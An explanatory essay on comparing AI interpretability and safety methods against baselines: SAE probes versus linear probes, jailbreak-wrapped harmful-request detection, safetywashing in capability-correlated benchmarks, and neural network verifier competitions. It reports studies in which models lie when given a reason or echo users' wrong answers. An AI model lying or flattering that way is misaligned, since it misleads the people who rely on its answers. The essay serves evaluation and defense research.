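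| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Steering win rate against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| SAE, feature picked with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested | not tested |
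| SAE, feature picked by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50% |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |

LoRA is a low-compute form of finetuning, which means training the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Wu and colleagues introduced the ReFT-r1 method in the same paper and entered it in their own benchmark, but it did not come first in either column.

The SAE's poor detection score came largely from its published feature labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to choose which feature to watch, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to difference in means. So in most cases the SAE had a feature that could detect the concept, but the published label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAE's results. But an SAE that needs labelled examples to find the right feature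 has lost its main advantage over a probe, and it still scored slightly lower.

The detection test was also rather easy. Counting words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. Language models write in recognisable patterns, which a word counter can exploit. AxBench is therefore good evidence that an SAE isn't needed to spot these concepts in these texts, but weaker evidence about which method is best for reading a model's internal state.

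The methods ranked differently on steering. The probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, and choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples did not improve its steering. Prompting steered best by a wide margin, and its lead grew on the larger model. This is unsurprising, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting is the obvious choice for a company that wants its chatbot to mention a topic. But safety researchers became interested in steering partly because attackers can persuade a model to ignore its instructions, and the AxBench score doesn't measure how well a method resists such attacks.

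### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which SAEs ought to help. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained logistic regression on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations, including plain logistic regression.

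With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, one will beat the baseline on some tasks by luck. To guard against this, the team chose methods as someone would who hadn't seen the test data. For each task, they picked the method that did best on a separate validation set and recorded its score on the test set. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAEs are useful, adding them should raise the average test score.

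With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or mislabelling up to half of the training examples. SAEs did not improve the average score in any of these conditions, although the researchers had expected them to help because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the data.

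SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, because it hardly responded to the phrase in any other language. A developer could not have learned this from the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms".

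The study also explains how an earlier gain had arisen. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their SAE probe took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while most ordinary probes look only at the last token. They had given their baseline the same treatment, but taking the maximum of each raw activation number works badly, because those numbers don't stand for anything individually. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 of their datasets:

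- When both kinds of probe saw only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets.
- When the SAE probe could draw on the whole text and the ordinary probe could not, SAE probes won on 19.6%.
- When the team added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

The sample is small, so the last drop reflects only a handful of datasets. Still, over half of the apparent wins disappeared once the ordinary probe also had access to the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues mention another paper, by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-relevant datasets. Those baselines also used only a single token.

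*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly misled the researchers at first, and that the improvements vanished when they searched hard for a strong baseline. The researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", so they are unlikely to have neglected the SAE side of the comparison.

### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the result most relevant to safety. They tested whether SAEs could detect harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 chat model, even when the user had wrapped the request in a jailbreak, a text designed to get past the model's refusals. The difficult part was generalising from training data with four jailbreaks to a final test with two others and requests from different sources. The final test also included harmless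 requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features did fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. The team wondered whether this was because Gemma Scope had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap.

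They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. This barely lowered the score on the training data, but lowered it by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks. The reconstruction had lost information that the probe needed in order to generalise.

The baseline scored 0.999, so the test could show that SAEs were inadequate but not that they were better. Smith and colleagues knew that SAEs might not win, and would have been encouraged if such a different kind of method had come close. They also point out that they had used SAEs to clean the data. Through an SAE feature for question marks, they found that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they removed this and similar giveaways before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on the new jailbreaks.

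The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They stress that their own experiment alone would not have justified this, and that they also relied on AxBench, the study of 113 tasks by Kantamneni and colleagues, and known defects of SAEs. These sources are only partly independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the study of 113 tasks, and all three groups relied mainly on Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with a different set of SAEs.

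Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the discussion of the post that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that it tested the idea that a classifier generalises better when restricted to a few concepts, which could be wrong even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts. He would accept a test in which a person reads the feature labels and chooses which features the classifier may use, since that at least uses the SAE's readability.

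One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. Both points seem right. The result is enough to choose a detector for harmful requests, since the linear probe is better and cheaper. It is weaker evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, because people defined the category "harmful intent" and the model's concepts may not match it.

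### Random features as a baseline

The probes and prompts show whether another method can do the same job. A random baseline shows whether the SAE learned anything at all.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which either the directions of the features or the pattern of their activity is random. If a score depends on what the SAE learned in training, the random versions should do much worse. They came close on all three measures:

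| Measure | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.90 interpretability score, though the score looks impressive on its own. This is probably because the activations are already highly organised. Even a random direction responds more to some kinds of text than to others, and a language model asked to say what those texts have in common will usually find something.

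The same study also tested SAEs on artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

A related check randomizes the language model's weights and trains the SAE as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues published the result in 2025 as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing from text, but its activations still depend on the input words, so an SAE can find a readable feature for a word or a group of words without revealing anything about what a model has learned. Researchers need this comparison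 to support a claim that a feature shows how a trained model works, and the random dictionary to support a claim that training the SAE was worthwhile.

Neither check proves that trained SAEs learn nothing, since the scores may be too crude to detect what they learn. Smith and colleagues had written that SAEs find far more structure than expected by chance. That may be true, but the usual scores can't establish it when random features score nearly as well.

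### A reply to AxBench

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is a partial rebuttal to AxBench. Its full title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the abstract claims only that SAEs with better labels come close to LoRA's AxBench score. The paper says plainly that SAEs still don't match prompting.

They made several changes at once:

- They replaced the published feature labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature received the tag whose posts it matched best.
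- They kept only the best matches. A tag had to occur at least 50 times, the feature had to pass a test that predicts how well it steers, and of the remaining pairs they kept the top 50 for each site.
- They tuned the steering strength for each feature, trying 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They believe that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, from 14 strengths and with fewer instructions. This change may therefore matter less than Jørgensen and Hansen think.
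- They mostly used SAEs with fewer active features, in different layers of the larger Gemma model, and set a feature to a fixed value where AxBench had added to the activation.

The selection changes the task. AxBench starts with a list of concepts and requires a method to handle all of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the SAE and keep only the concepts for which it has a good feature. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for the concept a developer needs.

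Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new concepts but did not rerun LoRA. Prompting's score also rose, probably because the tags are simpler than the old labels, and it stayed ahead of the SAE's. LoRA's score comes from AxBench, which used the old and often awkward concepts, and it might well have been higher on the new ones. The claim that SAEs are on a par with LoRA therefore rests on scores from two different tests, as does any claim that they beat difference in means.

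Their comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods were tested on the same concepts and instructions. On the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears, the SAE nearly matched prompting, whereas it had been far behind with the published labels. This supports AxBench's earlier suggestion, made about detection, that bad labels were hiding usable features. The researchers also tested whether their selection of features helped, and found that the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their old labels.

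The SAE still fell short mainly in quality. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. With the "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, it correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

They also found scoring errors by the language model used as a judge. For example, a feature tagged "Spain" made the model being tested write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it zero for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

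Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on one layer and seven of the eleven sites, and it also worked on the layer and sites they had held back. But when they tried the method on a Llama model with different SAEs, they could not steer the model well. So far, the improvement has been shown in only one family of models.

### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they cover only one kind of task. In AxBench and in the 113 classification tasks, the researcher names a concept and the method has to find or produce it. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, since they produce a long list of candidates that a researcher can search. A probe can't produce such a list, because someone has to choose examples of a concept before training it.

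Peng and colleagues' main example is a system that looks for what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an SAE on the headlines, picks the features that predict clicks, and turns their labels into hypotheses. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older methods based on topics and word sequences, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. These are real competing methods, though some of the researchers who built the system also wrote the position paper. In the other example, researchers traced how a model plans a rhyme before writing the line. They confirmed the finding by intervening in the model, but Peng and colleagues report no comparison with another way of finding it.

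An unreliable feature also does less harm in this kind of work. If a feature misses half the cases, so will a detector built on it. But when the feature only suggests a hypothesis, a researcher can then test that hypothesis directly, without the SAE.

The negative studies contain some mixed evidence about discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find flaws in two datasets. In one, texts written by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and those written by people in a space, so a classifier could tell them apart by their last character. The other dataset labelled sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and many of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also revealed both problems, but the researchers ran it after the SAE had shown them what to look for, much as Fort's small models received the function that contained the flaw. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would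 have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. Settling whether SAEs help discovery would require giving two teams the same flawed data, but only one of them an SAE, and counting the flaws each finds.

Marks argues that reading a model's features could also help detect kinds of dangerous thinking for which nobody can collect clean examples, a use that none of the experiments here tests. An honest model and one that tells people what they want to hear may give identical answers to every question whose answer people can check. A probe trained on those answers can't separate the two, but someone who can read the model's features might. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

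These comparisons show that a developer who wants to detect a known kind of harmful request, and who has labelled examples, should start with a linear probe and has little reason at present to use an SAE. Better SAEs could change that, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released over about two years, they found only a slight improvement, too small to distinguish from chance. In steering, SAEs also lost to simple methods, though better labels recovered part of the loss. Such results rule out a tool only for the job tested, with the data, models and competing methods used in the test. For other jobs, the tool's supporters still have to run the comparisons before anyone relies on it.

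## Safety benchmarks that rise with general ability

Researchers could test sparse autoencoders against probes and prompts because all three do the same job. When researchers score a whole model for safety, they can more easily overlook one baseline, a more capable model that nobody has tried to make safer.

A hypothetical company trains a model with a new honesty method. The model scores 70% on a test of truthfulness, while the company's previous model scored 55%. But the new model is also larger and was trained on more text. If an equally capable model would have scored 70% without the honesty method, the method did not improve the score.

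To find out whether its honesty training worked, the company needs a capability-matched baseline, a model of equal general ability without that training. Otherwise it may present ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety, perhaps without realizing it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave this practice its name and measured how many popular safety benchmarks allow it.

### Measuring the link with general ability

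Ren and colleagues used 26 open chat models and twelve capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Run every model on every capability benchmark. The scores form a table B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
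3. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. With weights w, the capability score of model i is w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂.
4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, and express the result so that a higher score means safer. For attacks, this means counting the ones that failed.
5. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

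The single capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ren and colleagues repeated the last step using an estimate of each model's training compute instead of the capability score, and the strong correlations remained. This check is useful because the compute estimate doesn't depend on their choice of capability benchmarks.

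### Which benchmarks followed ability

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The table shows some of the results for chat models. For comparison, MMLU, a general-knowledge test and one of the twelve capability benchmarks, has a correlation of 0.832 with the capability score. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
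|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| ANLI | Resistance to misleading language questions | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Absence of stereotypes | 0.285 |
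| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusal of harmful requests under attack | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 |

By this measure, TruthfulQA is almost as much a test of general ability as MMLU is. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model. On WMDP, a bigger model usually rates as less safe, because it knows more that could help someone build a weapon. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-5 may be more dangerous than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful content that GPT-2 could not.

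A benchmark's name and description are a poor guide to whether its scores rise with general ability. ANLI and HarmBench both test how a model handles hostile input, but ANLI scores have a strong positive correlation with capability, while HarmBench scores have a negative one. AdvGLUE, another robustness test, adds typos and distracting rewordings to questions from an older language benchmark. Its correlation with capability is 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the unaltered questions, so the attacks barely changed what the test measures. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with ability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they advise researchers to measure the correlation each time.

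A benchmark can be misused even when its creators warn against it. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions that invite a biased guess and, for contrast, questions whose text supplies the right answer. Scores on the second set correlate with capability at 0.768, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Ren and colleagues' clearest example concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, the score is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

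Take two invented models that answer the same 100 questions. Model A claims 70% confidence in every answer and gets 60 right. Model B claims 90% confidence and gets 80 right. Both are overconfident by ten percentage points, so B is no better calibrated than A. But their Brier scores differ:

A: 0.6 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.054 + 0.196 = 0.25

B: 0.8 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.008 + 0.162 = 0.17

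The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two terms. If c is the confidence and p is the share of answers that are right at that confidence, then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the model gets more answers right or becomes better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose A still got 60 right, but gave high confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 were right, and low confidence to the other 50, of which 15 were right. Its refinement term would fall from 0.24 to 0.15.

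The last column of this table shows model A after someone has corrected its overconfidence completely.

| | Model A | Model B | Model A, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Right answers | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Calibration term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Refinement term | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

A perfect calibration method improves A's Brier score by 0.01, while replacing A with the more accurate but equally overconfident B improves the score by 0.08. A leaderboard of Brier scores would therefore rank a developer who switched to B above one who fixed A's calibration. Comparing calibration methods only on model A avoids this problem, because a method that doesn't change the answers or how they are grouped can change only the first term.

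Real models show the same pattern. Across the chat models, the Brier score on MMLU had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the first term alone, had a correlation of 0.201. The separation was less clear on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the correlation for RMS calibration error was 0.479, above the researchers' limit for a low correlation.

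### What newer models show

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. Several groups have since examined newer models. Their results support the paper's central finding that some safety scores correlate with general ability and others don't, but they don't match some of its individual coefficients.

Some of the same researchers built a benchmark to separate accuracy from honesty, which TruthfulQA mixes (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). They first gave each model a reason to say something false, then asked it neutral questions to establish what it believed. They counted a lie only when the first statement contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.873 and with honesty at −0.599, so models trained with more compute generally knew more but were not more honest. The negative correlation may overstate the decline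 in honesty, because the benchmark never counts a lie when a model has no consistent belief, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

Weak models can look safe for a similar reason in tests of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. An agent that can't operate a phone won't send a harmful message with it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) therefore separates how often an agent does anything relevant at a risky moment from how often it then chooses the safe action. Across eight models, general ability correlated with the first at 0.906 and with the second at 0.239, though with so few models the second figure is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.8. But the study also compares two agents with nearly equal general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.0% of ordinary phone tasks and MobileAgent 3.5 completed 52.8%. When they did something relevant at a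 risky moment, Opus chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores models, including some of the newest, on both capability and the avoidance of physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score, 1.06 points above Kimi K2.6, but was barely safer than that model.

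*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a safety benchmark tracks general ability can depend on how researchers score it. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of record, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, correlated at only 0.16.

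The correlation can also depend on how many models researchers test. On the first nine models, the correlation for specificity had been 0.85. In another comparison, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 on seven models but 0.02 on 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of those 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Testing a handful of models is therefore not enough to show that a new benchmark is independent of ability.

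The 2024 result for sycophancy is the most doubtful now. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about their paper, the *Safetywashing* researchers predicted that this correlation might change as models improved, as it had for truthfulness. The later evidence is mixed:

- *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that larger Qwen 3 models gave in to users less often on medical questions. The trend was weaker among Llama 3 models.
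- *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds that larger models hold on to correct answers more reliably when a user states a wrong opinion.
- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds no significant trend by release date since 2024, although the first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones.
- In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 followed a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems and GPT-3.5 followed none. On easier questions, GPT-3.5 gave in 24% to 32% of the time. The paper's explanation is that GPT-3.5 could not construct an argument leading to the wrong answer on the hard problems.

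These tests don't all measure the same behaviour. The *Safetywashing* test measures how far a model repeats the answer its user prefers, while the medical test and the test of wrong opinions use questions with a correct answer. Knowing that answer helps a model resist agreeing with the user, so the reversal may come partly from this difference in the questions.

### What a correlation can't settle

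A benchmark can measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, and patients benefit whether or not safety researchers contributed. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. Their argument is about credit and effort. If a problem will shrink as models improve anyway, they argue, safety researchers should work on others. A hospital choosing between two models can still use a benchmark whose scores rise with ability, but a researcher claiming that a new method caused the improvement needs to rule out general ability as the cause.

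A low correlation with general ability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores wouldn't correlate with it either. R-Judge's specificity barely correlates with general ability, but a model that called every record safe would have perfect specificity.

The cause of a correlation is also uncertain. In the discussion of the post, one reader pointed out that abler models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. One of the researchers agreed that nobody should read the correlations as causal, and thought they were most meaningful among models built with the same techniques. The *Safetywashing* data show how much training can matter. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.792 among base models, which have not yet had training as chatbots, compared with −0.314 among chat models.

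Across 100 combinations of ten models and ten languages in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), higher scores on a general-knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted the average for each model and each language. This adjustment also removes any real safety advantage of the more capable models. But it does show that, beyond those averages, a model's knowledge score in a particular language barely helped predict how vulnerable it was in that language.

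Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models ranged from very small to fairly large, and eight came from one family, Qwen 1.5. A benchmark can follow ability closely across such a range and still show real differences in safety among the few leading models that a company might buy.

### Holding the base model fixed

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by testing one base model with and without the safety method, so that a newer or larger model can't explain any gain. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this with the MASK benchmark. Without steering, Llama-3.3-70B gave honest answers 53.6% of the time. Three ways of steering its activations towards honesty raised the figure to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

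In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule to hold the model fixed would last. Early image recognition researchers proposed controlling for general ability when scoring robustness to corrupted pictures, but later work drifted towards scores without that control. The paper argues that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under strong pressure to raise their scores by any means, and using a more capable model is an easy way to do so. It favours building the control into the benchmark, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

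That is a reasonable worry about the habits of a whole field, although they also mention an area, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, where researchers commonly do hold the model fixed. It is no reason to distrust a particular study that has done so. Built-in controls can also be incomplete, as the PIQA result shows. The two remedies work well together, and anyone who claims that a method makes models safer should report:

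- the safety score of the same base model with and without the method, under the same test conditions;
- the general ability of both versions, because a method that damages a model can make it look safer;
- the safety score expected from capability alone, estimated from other models that don't use the method.

The third figure is especially important when a developer has built the method into a new model and has no version without it. In the invented case at the beginning, suppose the old model's 55% was typical for its ability, and that models without the honesty method gain 4 percentage points for each unit of capability. If the new model is 3 units more capable, its expected score is 55 + 3 × 4 = 67%. The company can credit the method with at most 3 of the 15 points the new model gained. If ordinary models often score 5 points above or below what is expected, even those 3 points may be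 due to chance.

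## Neural network verifiers: a field that compares its tools every year

A formal verifier for neural networks tries to prove something about every input in a region, whereas a safety benchmark only shows how a model behaves on the inputs it contains. The researchers who build these verifiers have compared them in a yearly competition since 2020, and the comparisons have exposed claimed proofs that were wrong.

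### What a verifier proves

The user of a verifier supplies a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier then tries to prove that

h(x) > 0 for every x in C,

where C is the region and h(x) is a number that is positive when the output for x satisfies the condition. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, use the standard example of an image classifier. C contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photo by at most a small amount ε, and h(x) is the correct class's lead over the best-scoring wrong class. If h(x) is positive throughout C, no change of that size can make the network misclassify the photo.

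A run can end in three ways. The verifier proves the condition, finds a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the condition), or runs out of time or gives up without an answer. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false statement proven, and complete if it would always reach the right answer given enough time.

### From interval bounds to branch and bound

Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

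a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), output y = a + b.

The region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the condition is y < 1.5. The condition holds because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 in this region.

The simplest method carries an interval through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the intervals puts y between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this doesn't prove the 1.5 limit. The bound is too loose because it allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, although a is 1 only when x = 1 and b is 1 only when x = −1.

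Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping track of x. It replaces each neuron with straight lines that lie above and below it. If a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

Here that gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the condition.

In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the real neurons add up from layer to layer until the final bound is too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound. In the small network, even interval bounds are enough once the region is split at x = 0. For negative x, a is 0 and b is at most 1, while for positive x, b is 0 and a is at most 1. The two halves cover the whole region, so y ≤ 1 throughout.

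Some verifiers split the input region like this. Others pick a neuron whose input could have either sign and treat the two signs as separate cases, because in each case the ReLU is exactly a straight line. With 30 such neurons there could be over a billion combinations, so the verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is good enough. Tighter bounds therefore save a lot of splitting, and most of the competition between verifiers is about computing them quickly.

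### How the competition makes results comparable

Before the competition, it was hard to tell which verifier was best. König (2025) observes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that researchers usually tested a new method on a few benchmarks, often created for the purpose, against baselines chosen for unclear reasons. Several methods were supposedly the state of the art, but no one had compared them directly.

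The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) removes many of these differences. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the rules:

- All networks use one file format, ONNX, and all conditions use another, VNN-LIB, so every tool receives the same problem.
- The organisers run the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines. Teams can choose a machine with a graphics processor (GPU) or one with many ordinary processors, but the machines cost the same.
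- Each problem, called an instance, has a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark may add up to at most six hours.
- Teams fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets.

To support the last rule, people who propose a benchmark should generate its instances from a random seed, according to the VNN-COMP website. Developers can study the kind of problem in advance, but not the exact instances.

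A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. Suppose a tool is unsure and guesses, and a share q of its guesses is wrong. Its average gain per guess is

10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q.

This is positive only if q is below 1/16, so guessing improves a tool's score only if fewer than one in 16 guesses is wrong. The heavy penalty is appropriate because users of these tools expect a proof.

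The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the rescaled scores. Without rescaling, benchmarks with more instances would count for more, and in 2025 a single benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 40% of the instances in the main track.

### The results in 2025 and 2026

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The main track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 instances, so the highest possible score was 1,600.

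| Tool | Score, 2025 | Instances solved, 2025 | Place, 2025 | Place, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 7 | 12 |

A yearly competition also makes progress visible. Its ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, individual instances took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. This also suggests that the benchmark has become too easy to rank the best tools. On seven of the 16 benchmarks, at least three tools shared the top score.

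*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and a main track that grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, and second place went to a newcomer, vibecheck, whose developers had Anthropic's Claude models write it over two months. Without a shared test, it would probably have taken much longer to find out how vibecheck compared with established tools.

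Kaulen, one of the organisers, also entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries linear bounds, and gives up if neither works. It never splits a problem into cases. If it solves nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark is too easy to measure progress, much as the packet-counting rule showed for the Mirai recording. SuperSimple came ninth, ahead of four more elaborate tools. This may be partly because it entered every benchmark, whereas nnenum, for example, entered only twelve. Its rank therefore shows how far a simple method can get in the whole competition, but not that it beats nnenum on the networks both can handle.

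### Why a proof still needs a comparison

A valid proof holds whatever other tools can do, but a user normally gets only a verdict of "holds" from a verifier. That verdict is only as reliable as the software that produced it, and a program can have bugs even if the method it implements is sound.

Usually nobody knows the correct answers, so the competition can't simply check these verdicts against them. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it to check. If no tool finds a counterexample, the competition counts every claimed proof as correct, though all of them may be wrong.

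This changes the calculation about guessing. If the organisers catch only a share c of the wrong answers, the uncaught ones earn 10 points each, and the average gain per guess becomes

10(1 − qc) − 150qc = 10 − 160qc.

If they catch half, guessing pays as long as fewer than one guess in eight is wrong. If they catch none, it always pays.

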